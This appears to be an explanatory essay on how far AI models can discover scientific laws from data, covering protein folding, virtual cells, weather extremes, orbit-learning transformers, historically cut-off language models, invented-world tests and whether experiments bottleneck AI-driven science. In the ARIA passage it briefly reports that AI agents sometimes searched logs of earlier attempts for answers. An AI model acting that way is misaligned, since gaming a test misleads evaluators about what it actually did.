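Many proteins change shape as they work, but the archive usually records only one or a few of their shapes. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested AlphaFold on proteins that switch between two different folds. It succeeded for 35% of those that were probably in its training data, and for only one of seven that were not. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, predicts a range of shapes for each protein. To make this possible, its developers added other kinds of data, including large simulations of moving proteins and laboratory measurements of stability.

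AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* tests it and three similar models on CDK2, an enzyme that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. All four models correctly predicted how ATP binds to the natural enzyme, and AlphaFold 3 was accurate to 0.2 ångströms. The researchers then changed every amino acid in the binding site to glycine, the smallest one. This removed the positive charges that had held the negatively charged ATP in place, but all four models still put ATP in the same site. They had apparently learned where ATP sits in this enzyme but not the physical interactions that hold it there.

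One enzyme is a small sample, but other studies have found similar problems. In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested such models on 2,600 structures released after the models' training cutoff, and found that they were less accurate on structures less similar to those in the training data. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, from June 2026, reports that predicted shapes can stay the same under mutations that should change them, and that the models' confidence scores can also fail.

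The training data probably explain much of this. Laboratories mostly determine the structures of proteins that fold properly, and evolution mostly preserves sequences that work, so the structure and sequence data contain few examples of broken proteins. A drug designer who wants to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding therefore needs predictions about cases that are rare in the data.

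### Virtual cells

Biologists want a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or a change in its genes. Nobody has equations for this, but researchers have measured gene activity in many millions of individual cells. Developers have used these measurements to train *foundation models*, large models that learn from broad data and that users then adapt to particular tasks.

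Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with some very simple rules. Their first test used an experiment in which other scientists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The main simple rule just adds the two separate effects:

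$$\hat y=y^A+y^B-y^{\varnothing}$$

Here $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the activity of every gene after changing gene $A$ or gene $B$ alone, and $y^{\varnothing}$ is the activity in unchanged cells. The score was the distance between the predicted and measured activity of the 1,000 most active genes:

$$L_2=\sqrt{\sum_g(\hat y_g-y_g)^2}$$

All seven models had substantially larger errors than the rule, which used no data on pairs at all.

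The rule does well because most effects do add up. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found clear exceptions in only 5,035 of 124,000 measurements, or about 4%. A virtual cell would be most useful for predicting those exceptions, but here too, none of the models did better than assuming that nothing changes.

In a second test, the models had to predict the effects of changing single genes that were missing from their training data. None consistently did better than always predicting the average effect of the other changes. The best method was a simple linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in a different type of cell. Training on unaltered cells helped very little. This fits the general difficulty of inferring the effects of interventions from observations, and suggests that data from more interventions would help more than data from more unaltered cells.

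Defenders of the deep models object that the usual scores don't reflect what the models have learned. In an invented example, changing one gene shifts the activity of 10 others by 1 unit each and leaves 990 alone. A prediction of no change gets an $L_2$ error of $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2. A prediction that includes all 10 shifts but is off by 0.15 on each of the 1,000 genes gets an error of 4.7. The second prediction scores worse, although a biologist would learn much more from it.

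The objection is reasonable, but it does not explain the models' poor results in this study. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result with several other scores, including ones based on the genes that changed most. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures and concludes that the question is still open.

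Data quality is another problem. Some attempts to change a gene fail, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did not remove these from the data. Handling the cells may also cause similar changes whichever gene the scientists target, in which case an average of past results will predict the next one quite well. *Systema*, a framework designed to separate such shared changes from each gene's specific effects, found that simple averages performed about as well as established models on ten datasets.

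The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran a public competition in 2025 to predict the effects of reducing gene activity in human stem cells. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. Arc's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not yet consistently outperform simple baselines. The blog post *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that the scoring was also easy to exploit, because participants could multiply their scores by transforming their predictions mathematically, and that transformed random data sometimes beat the top models.

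Turbine, a company whose regression model ranked near the top, is more hopeful. Its *How did we get a regression model to the top* argues that, with relevant data, predictions of some effects can match laboratory experiments almost as closely as repeated experiments match each other, but that predicting across different kinds of laboratory test remains unsolved. Newer work has not clearly changed the picture. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported that a method without neural networks did at least as well as deep models on four datasets.

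### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have equations that work, so they can measure what a learned model gains or loses without them. A typical learned weather model takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in produces a forecast for many days ahead. Chaos limits these forecasts as it does physics-based ones, and most learned models still need a starting state that a physics-based system has estimated from recent observations.

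The training data come mainly from ERA5, a *reanalysis* by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis combines past observations with a physical simulation, which fills the gaps between weather stations, balloons and satellites. The models therefore learn a good deal of physics indirectly, along with the simulation's errors.

The best learned models now beat physical ones on standard scores. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, Google's WeatherNext Cyclones. It was significantly more accurate than ECMWF's ensemble in 99.2% of comparisons across variables, altitudes and times up to 15 days ahead. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts, often 50, that represents the range of likely outcomes.

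However, average scores depend mostly on ordinary weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading learned models on weather in 2020 that broke local records set between 1979 and 2017. The test included 162,751 heat records, counting each place and time separately. ECMWF's physical forecast was more accurate than all three models for record heat, cold and wind at almost all forecast lengths. The more the heat exceeded the old record, the more the learned models underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

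That conclusion does not follow from the growing errors alone. Each of the three models gives a single forecast, close to the average of the likely outcomes. Suppose the temperature on a certain kind of day averages 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the old record is 40 °C. A perfect forecast of the average is 38 °C. By the formula that describes publication bias, the days that break the record average about 41.1 °C, so the forecast is 3.1 °C too low on those days. On days that beat the record by at least 2 °C, it is 4.7 °C too low. The error grows with the margin even though the forecast of the average is perfect.

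Zhang and colleagues knew about this effect. They also compared cases selected by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, and counted false alarms as well as missed records. The physical model still did better. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the ranking depends strongly on how a score penalises misses and false alarms, and that all the models contain similar information about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model's forecasts in the same way, and two of the three learned models were then the most informative in most settings.

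Comparing ensembles avoids much of the difficulty, because an ensemble can give a record some probability even if its average forecast is below the record. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble for 2022 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. The better learned ensemble, WeatherNext 2, had a 24% lower Brier score for record heat than the physical ensemble three days ahead. Depending on the forecast length, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's share of these misses to a similar level, but lowered its Brier score by only 14%.

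*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also found that learned ensembles did better than the physical ensemble on record heat and cold, though results for wind were mixed. The advantage for heat grew as the threshold rose further above the old record. However, only 28 measurements passed the highest threshold, and on those, three of the four learned ensembles did worse than the physical one in forecasts two days ahead. Their better overall scores came from fewer false alarms. The results also depended on the dataset used as the truth, and for single forecasts in 2020, the choice of dataset alone could reverse the ranking for temperature.

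These studies are good evidence that learned models can forecast weather that breaks local records. They are weaker evidence that the models can forecast weather unlike anything in their training data, because a record in one place may be ordinary weather somewhere else.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by training versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, with and without the strongest tropical cyclones (roughly Categories 3 to 5). They then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 storms, whose central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The version trained without strong cyclones had seen no tropical pressures below 988 hectopascals, and its forecasts barely went below 980. When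 a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

Removing the same number of other examples at random did little harm, so the smaller amount of training data was not the cause. The model forecast everyday weather as well as the other versions did, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

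The researchers also removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data. The model could still predict some Category 5 storms there, presumably because it had learned from similar storms in other oceans. Strong storms outside the tropics had equally low pressures but did not help the model predict Category 5 storms, because different physical processes drive them.

The same distinction may explain a successful forecast of extreme rain. In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai almost twice as much rain in 12 hours as any in the local training data. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report that two learned models predicted most of this rain five days ahead. The researchers think the models learned from similar storms in other regions, which had brought at least as much rain. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated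 from weaker storms. ECMWF's physical model also forecast the event well.

Learned models have had particular trouble with the peak winds of cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that a learned ensemble predicted the paths of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than ECMWF's physical ensemble, but underestimated their strongest winds. The ERA5 reanalysis also underestimates these winds, because its grid is too coarse to resolve them.

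More measurements helped with this problem. Alet and colleagues trained WeatherNext Cyclones on about 20 terabytes of gridded weather data and a table of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which takes up only about 10 megabytes. It forecast cyclone strength better than a specialised high-resolution physical model. Weather agencies had compiled the table over decades, so no new experiment was needed, but the model could not have learned the true wind speeds from the reanalysis alone.

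### Why the three cases differ

| | Existing data | Stability of the rules | Time to check a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein shapes | About 170,000 structures by 2020, plus many related sequences | The same physics for every protein | Often months |
| Cell responses | Few of the possible changes, in few cell types | Responses vary with cell type and conditions | Often weeks |
| Weather | Decades of global records | The same physics everywhere, in a changing climate | Days |

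When data are dense, a new case is likely to resemble an old one. The years from 1979 to 2017 provide about 57,000 six-hourly snapshots of the whole atmosphere. A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which form about 200 million possible pairs of genes. The experiment used in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' first test covered 124 of those pairs. Doses, timing and cell types multiply the possibilities. The number of cells measured is therefore a poor guide to how well the data cover the question.

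A model can apply what it learned in one place to another when the same rules hold in both, as one apparently did with the Dubai storm. The basic chemistry is also the same in every cell, but the measurements leave out much of what determines a response, such as which proteins are present. The same change to a gene can therefore have different effects in two cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that predictions carried over better for genes that behaved more similarly in the two types of cell. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets a harder test, asking for predictions in six cell lines without providing any examples of how those cells respond.

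Quick checks help developers find where a model fails. Weather forecasters can compare every forecast with what happened, and Alet and colleagues retrained their model with each new year of data. Protein researchers have to wait for laboratories to determine new structures, but CASP then gives them a trusted test. A laboratory can often check a prediction about a cell within weeks, but a quick check helps less while researchers disagree about which errors matter.

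## Have AI systems worked out laws from the evidence they were given?

A model can learn to predict accurately without learning the law behind its data. Kepler's ellipses gave the positions of the planets, but Newton's law of gravity also applied to falling apples, tides and comets. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

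Researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of each sun and its planets at regular intervals. They then trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next positions. On systems it had not seen, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that every planet stays where it is.

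### The inductive bias probe

A learning system's *inductive bias* is its tendency to extend a few examples to new cases in some ways rather than others. Someone who thinks in Newton's terms would expect the answers to depend on the *state* of a solar system, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues therefore *fine-tuned* the transformer, or trained it a little further, on small sets of examples whose answers depended only on the state, and then looked at how it extended those answers to new cases. They call this method an inductive bias probe.

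The probe is easiest to define when there are only a few possible states and every answer is 0 or 1. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that belongs to input $x$, and $m(x)$ the network's prediction after fine-tuning. Over many small sets of examples, the probe estimates two probabilities:

$$P\bigl(m(x)=m(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\bigl(m(x)\neq m(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\bigr)$$

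Both scores should be high if the network relies on the state. A network that gives the same answer for every input scores perfectly on one and zero on the other. For orbits, where states vary continuously, the probe compares the network's predictions with those of a simple model that receives the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

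Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force of gravity, which in Newton's law is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. They then ran *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits the data, on its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five did not contain the distance $r$. The search returns a formula for any input, so these formulas should not be taken literally, but they suggest that the predictions followed no simple law. The same search found Newton's law every time when the predictions came from a basic method that was given the true state.

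That comparison was not quite fair, because the basic method received the masses while the transformer saw only positions. The force depends on the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from its path because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a sun. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the transformer two true force values from each test orbit. In another test they rescaled the forces so that the masses cancelled, and in a third they trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The transformers failed every time, so missing information is probably not the whole explanation.

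Three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did badly when tested. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the values at the other 440 without being told that they were forces. The sun was at the origin, so a student could have found the pattern by trying a few powers of the distance. But the test covered only five solar systems, and these models date from 2025.

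### Kepler or Newton?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the transformer's failure to three design choices. One was that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code, which started out random. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead.

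This change made small errors build up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to cope with its own errors. It then predicted orbits well, but still in Kepler's way, by fitting an ellipse to the path so far.

The third change produced Newtonian behaviour. Liu and colleagues let the network see only the two most recent positions. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position as approximately

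$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The last term comes from the pull of gravity. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so the network has to calculate something equivalent to the force. Liu and colleagues checked for this with *linear probes*, which test whether a weighted sum of the network's internal values matches a given quantity. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

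| Positions visible to the network | Match with the force | Match with the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A transformer can represent Newton's force without anyone programming the formula into it. But Liu and colleagues gave the network two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need two. The Keplerian network, which saw 100 positions, made better long-range predictions, so a developer who selected for accuracy would have kept it instead. Every orbit in their data also had the same $GM$. If the suns had differed in mass, the network would have needed a third position to work out how strong the pull was.

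The training data for both networks did little to distinguish Newton's laws from Kepler's. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Real planets disturb each other's orbits, as Neptune disturbs that of Uranus. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from about 30 years of real Solar System data, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into their network.

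Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their network never outputs a law. The researchers were able to use probes to find the force because they knew to look for it, which nobody could do for an unknown law.

### Models that have read only old texts

Language models have read about Newton and Einstein, so they can state known laws from memory. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested avoiding this problem by giving an AI system everything known before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (Zhang, 2026, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*).

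In a more detailed proposal, the Einstein Test, a committee would choose a past breakthrough and assemble the knowledge that came before it. The AI system could request experiments, and a team of experts would supply the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them. To pass, the system would have to produce a theory equivalent to the historical one or better. This version therefore tests whether a system can do science, including choosing experiments, and not just reason from a fixed record.

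Michael Hla made an early attempt at something similar. He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from before 1900, then asked it about observations that had led physicists to relativity and quantum theory. However, he used a modern language model to help train it and to grade its answers, and he had doubts about what the results showed.

Those doubts are reasonable. A grader familiar with relativity may read it into a vague answer, and a modern model used in training can pass on modern ideas. The questions can also give away part of the answer, because a person who knows which experiments turned out to matter will ask about those. Even genuine old texts contain hints. In 1889, the physicist George FitzGerald suggested that moving objects contract, an idea that later became part of special relativity.

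Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) announced a larger historical model in *Introducing talkie*. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, it has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. For comparison, its developers also trained a model with the same design and amount of computation on modern text. Researchers cannot use talkie to test whether a model could discover relativity or quantum mechanics, because physicists had published both by 1931. But they could test it on later discoveries, such as nuclear fission in 1938.

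Talkie's developers measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes their finding that surprise increases after the training cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. This suggests that not much later text entered the training data. But an average over many events would not reveal a few misdated pages, and one page could be enough to reveal a theory. The chat version was also trained using a modern language model's judgments of its answers. This training was meant to improve how well it follows instructions, so it may have added little knowledge of physics, but the developers would have to test for that.

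Both models are also small. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. That comes to about $2\times10^{22}$ operations for Talkie and, for a single pass through the text, $4\times10^{20}$ for Hla's model. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at around $2\times10^{25}$, a thousand times Talkie's total. If Talkie failed to anticipate fission, we would learn very little about what a much larger model could do. A larger historical model may be difficult to build, because developers now train on trillions of tokens and far less text survives from before 1931.

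### Laws of invented worlds

Testing models on invented worlds avoids the shortage of old text, because a large modern model cannot have read the answer. Zhang gave three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of each of three worlds, one of them based on Aristotle's physics. The models could not run experiments. They had to propose rules, restate them precisely, predict what would happen in new situations and then review their own work. Zhang banned words such as "mass" and "acceleration" to discourage them from reusing textbook physics. Each model had five attempts at each world, and an attempt passed only if every step before the review was correct.

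| World | Main rule | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| $F=mv$ | A push sets an object's speed, not its acceleration | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | Objects move towards their natural places, and other motion stops when the pushing stops | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second | 0 of 15 |

The pass rates are low partly because some well-reasoned attempts failed on presentation. In the $F=mv$ world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five attempts, but three failed because the list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. If the lists had not been judged on this, 9 of the 15 attempts would have passed. Gemini did much worse, using the real law, $F=ma$, in four of its five attempts.

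In Decay World, the models never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions were the wrong size. Zhang says the most common mistake was to assume that energy was what decayed. For example, a spring's swing in this world shrinks from 10 centimetres to 3.7 centimetres in 100 seconds. The energy of a real spring grows with the square of its swing, so if the energy shrank by 1% per second, the swing would still be about 6 centimetres by then.

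The zero pass rate also reflects strict marking. Each attempt included four numerical predictions. If each had an independent 62% chance of being right, all four would be right about 14% of the time. Some of the models' mistakes may also come from uncertainty about which quantities the rule covers. A pendulum's height above its lowest point depends on roughly the square of its swing, so under ordinary geometry the two cannot both shrink by 1% per second.

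The model's reviews of its own work are more worrying, because a system that can't run experiments depends on such checks to find its mistakes. Across the three worlds, 30 attempts contained an error in the rules or predictions, and in 22 of them the review reported no error.

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test in which the AI system could run experiments. ARIA, a British government research funder, built a system called Albert that uses a language model to propose hypotheses, choose which to test and operate simulated instruments. Albert explored five invented worlds, each with about five hidden rules. The worlds covered chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. An attempt could last up to 24 hours.

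With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two chemistry rules. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of ecology, genetics and physics. Scores had improved considerably as new models came out over about six months.

These scores overstate how reliable Albert's conclusions are. ARIA counted only the best of three attempts in each world. A system that solves a world completely 30% of the time has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, but a scientist without the answers would not know which attempt to believe. ARIA also did not penalise wrong rules, so a theory with five true rules and ten false ones would get full marks.

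Albert's results are evidence about discovery through experiment rather than deduction from existing data. GPT-5.5 took both Zhang's test and ARIA's, but the worlds and scoring differed too much for a comparison to show how much experimenting helped. For a fair comparison, one copy of a model could control the instruments while another received only a fixed set of earlier results. ARIA would also have to isolate the copies from each other, because in early runs its agents sometimes looked for answers in the logs of previous attempts.

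### Can language models form new explanations?

Zahavy argues that current language models cannot do what Einstein did, however much data they have. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. He thinks language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the kind of abduction that produces new basic principles.

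Zahavy thinks this leap depends on physical experience. Einstein imagined a man falling from a roof, realised that the man would not feel his own weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are closely related. A language model has only descriptions of falling. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems realistic simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

Old descriptions of falling could mislead. In Jules Verne's *Around the Moon* (1870), travellers coasting through space float only where the pulls of the Earth and the Moon balance. Real travellers would float the whole time they were coasting, because they and their capsule fall together. This follows from Newton's laws, so a careful reasoner could have corrected Verne without ever having felt weightless.

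The tests in invented worlds also count against Zahavy's strongest claim. GPT-5.5 worked out the $F=mv$ rules with no physical experience of that world and from twelve written descriptions, which is too few for statistical pattern-finding. Zahavy says that ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from a few coloured grids, require an abductive leap. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the benchmark's first version.

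Zahavy can reasonably reply that these puzzles leave out the physical side of Einstein's thought experiment, as he already says. The invented worlds also used familiar ideas such as pushes and speeds, and the models were told that there were rules to find, whereas nobody had told Einstein that gravity needed a new theory. The results therefore show that language models can form some explanations that are new to them, but not that they can invent a concept as unfamiliar as curved spacetime.

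Zahavy also cites Vafa and colleagues' study as evidence that AI systems rely on shortcuts. But their main network was not trained on any text, and Liu and colleagues got a different result from a similar network by changing how they gave it the data. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model could propose a new theory.

Hassabis's test, which gives a model everything known before 1911, would not settle the dispute either. Einstein published his idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907, so the model could read it. The model would still have to find the right mathematics, but Zahavy already accepts that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. Testing whether a model could come up with the idea on its own would require a cutoff before 1907.

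## How much would better reasoning reduce the need for experiments?

An AI system that could invent theories as well as Einstein did would still need evidence to show which ones were true. Most people who expect very capable AI accept this. They disagree about how many new experiments such a system would need and how much waiting for results would slow it down.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that experiments would hold AIs back much less than people assume. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* compares research to a three-hour shopping trip, with thinking as the two hours on horseback and experiments as the hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, because the hour in the shop stays the same. But a good enough thinker could also spend less time on experiments. It might realise that old observations already contain the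 answer, find a quicker test that is just as reliable, run many rough tests in parallel, or combine several tests and separate the results afterwards.

The Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget after researchers improved their methods and equipment. This shows that clever people can speed up measurement, but the researchers still had to read the DNA.

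Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building a device that works whichever theory is right. They mention GPS satellites, which they say carried one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. In fact, engineers gave a 1977 test satellite a single correction for relativity that they could switch on from the ground. They measured the clock for about 20 days before switching it on. This precaution let them launch before settling the question, but they still settled it by measurement.

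### Amodei's middle position

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help with each task. A laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow may gain little from more thought, just as an air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. Many experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones. Sometimes the data don't exist. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

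He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks most progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool, and that a few people make these discoveries repeatedly. This suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. He is very sceptical that AI could compress 100 years of progress into one, because experiments and equipment need several rounds of improvement.

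Amodei points out that biologists knew about CRISPR for 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. Better reasoning could probably have shortened that gap. In 2005 three groups searched DNA databases and found that parts of CRISPR match the DNA of viruses, which suggested that CRISPR protects bacteria against them. But confirming this required an experiment, done in 2007, and turning the system into a tool required more laboratory work.

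Amodei's forecast assumes that AI systems will direct laboratories, so it does not imply that they could deduce the same results from existing data. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats his definition of powerful AI, including the caveat that the slow response of the physical world may limit such a system. Some readers think he is too cautious, since nobody knows what a far better reasoner could extract from today's data.

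### Reasons for doubt

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that we cannot use theory to deduce facts that depend on history. In his example, someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power might work out that DNA is possible, but not that human bodies use it, because that depends on how life began and evolved. Doctors learned such facts by looking, and Nielsen expects them to discover whole systems in the body that are still unknown.

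Nielsen's argument applies only to facts that nobody has recorded, since an AI system could read about DNA in a textbook. He also expects reasoning to achieve a lot where an accurate theory already includes the relevant facts. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Its inventors found it by thinking about existing mathematics and computing.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Michael Nielsen*, Nielsen attributes AlphaFold's success mainly to data gathering. Laboratories spent several billion dollars determining the protein structures it learned from, and the AI model cost very little by comparison. Biologists had already paid for those structures, so AlphaFold arguably got much more out of old experiments, but few fields have a similar archive.

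titotal, who disputed the claim about the falling apple, emphasises computation. An AI system can look up the laws of physics, but it can't apply them exactly to most real objects in any practical amount of time. It may also lack facts about the particular object. If a password is the name of someone's first cat, and nobody wrote the name down, a perfect model of physics won't help anyone guess it.

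These problems get worse when a plan has many untested stages, because errors compound, as they do in an argument that combines several findings. Testing after each stage lets an engineer fix a failure before starting the next.

In *Could AI slow science?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, yet progress has been constant or has even slowed. They think AI companies are speeding up the production of research without understanding what limits progress. This is a good argument against counting papers or hypotheses as discoveries. It applies less to a much better reasoner, which might produce fewer papers and choose better problems.

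### A simple speed-up model

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much the slow part of a process limits the whole. Let $e$ be the share of a project's time that experiments take. If thinking becomes $s$ times as fast and the time spent on experiments falls by a factor of $r$, the project speeds up by

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1-e}{s}+\dfrac{e}{r}}$$

Suppose experiments take 30% of a project's time. Even if thinking becomes instant, the project can be at most $1/0.3$, or 3.3, times as fast. If better reasoning also halves the time spent on experiments, the limit is $1/0.15$, or 6.7. The table gives the limits for instant thinking.

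| Share of time spent on experiments | Experiments unchanged | Experiments halved | Experiments cut to a sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The answer depends heavily on how much of the work better reasoning could speed up, and estimates of this share are usually guesses. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project. Doing both 100 times as fast would save less than 5% of the total time. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address 30% of what slows down progress in aviation, which limits the speed-up to a factor of about 1.4.

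The model treats a project as a fixed series of steps, but laboratories can run independent experiments at the same time. Twelve one-month experiments take a year if each depends on the one before, but a month if they are independent and there are enough laboratories. Better instruments can also shorten each experiment.

Better reasoning may help most by avoiding failed projects. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If an AI system chose candidates well enough to raise this to two in ten, companies would need to test half as many candidates per successful drug, even if every trial took as long as it does now.

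The model can also overestimate the benefit of better reasoning. Scientists do much of their thinking while experiments run, so faster thinking may save less time than the formula predicts. And if AI produces ten times as many good proposals, they may have to wait for the same laboratories and patients.

### Choosing the most informative experiment

*Optimal experimental design* means choosing the experiment that should teach us the most for its cost. Statisticians often measure uncertainty by *entropy*, $H=-\sum p\log_2p$, where the sum runs over the probabilities of the competing hypotheses. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero. The *expected information gain* of an experiment $d$ is the average fall in entropy over its possible results $y$:

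$$\text{EIG}(d)=H_{\text{prior}}-\sum_yP(y\mid d)\,H_{\text{posterior}}(y)$$

In the cooled mice, for example, the amounts of each chemical could not show whether brain cells were recycling nucleotides or making them from scratch. Suppose a biologist thinks the two explanations are equally likely and has two possible tests. Measuring another chemical would point to the right explanation 70% of the time. Giving the mice a labelled raw material that cells use only when making nucleotides from scratch would do so 95% of the time.

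| Test | Probability of the favoured explanation afterwards | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Another chemical amount | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| Labelled raw material | 95% | 0.71 bits |

She would need to repeat the weaker test 15 times and take the majority result to be right 95% of the time, so one well-chosen test replaces 15 poor ones. If the weaker test takes a day and the labelled one takes a month, though, the 15 repeats are quicker. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of trade in mind, but it works only if the errors in the repeats are independent.

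Choosing experiments well can also be hard. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 from a list of 100, and Rinesi notes in a newsletter about AI that designing the best experiments can be as complex as analysing the results. The calculation of expected gain also covers only the hypotheses the biologist has listed. If the real explanation isn't among them, the test with the highest expected gain may be the wrong one.

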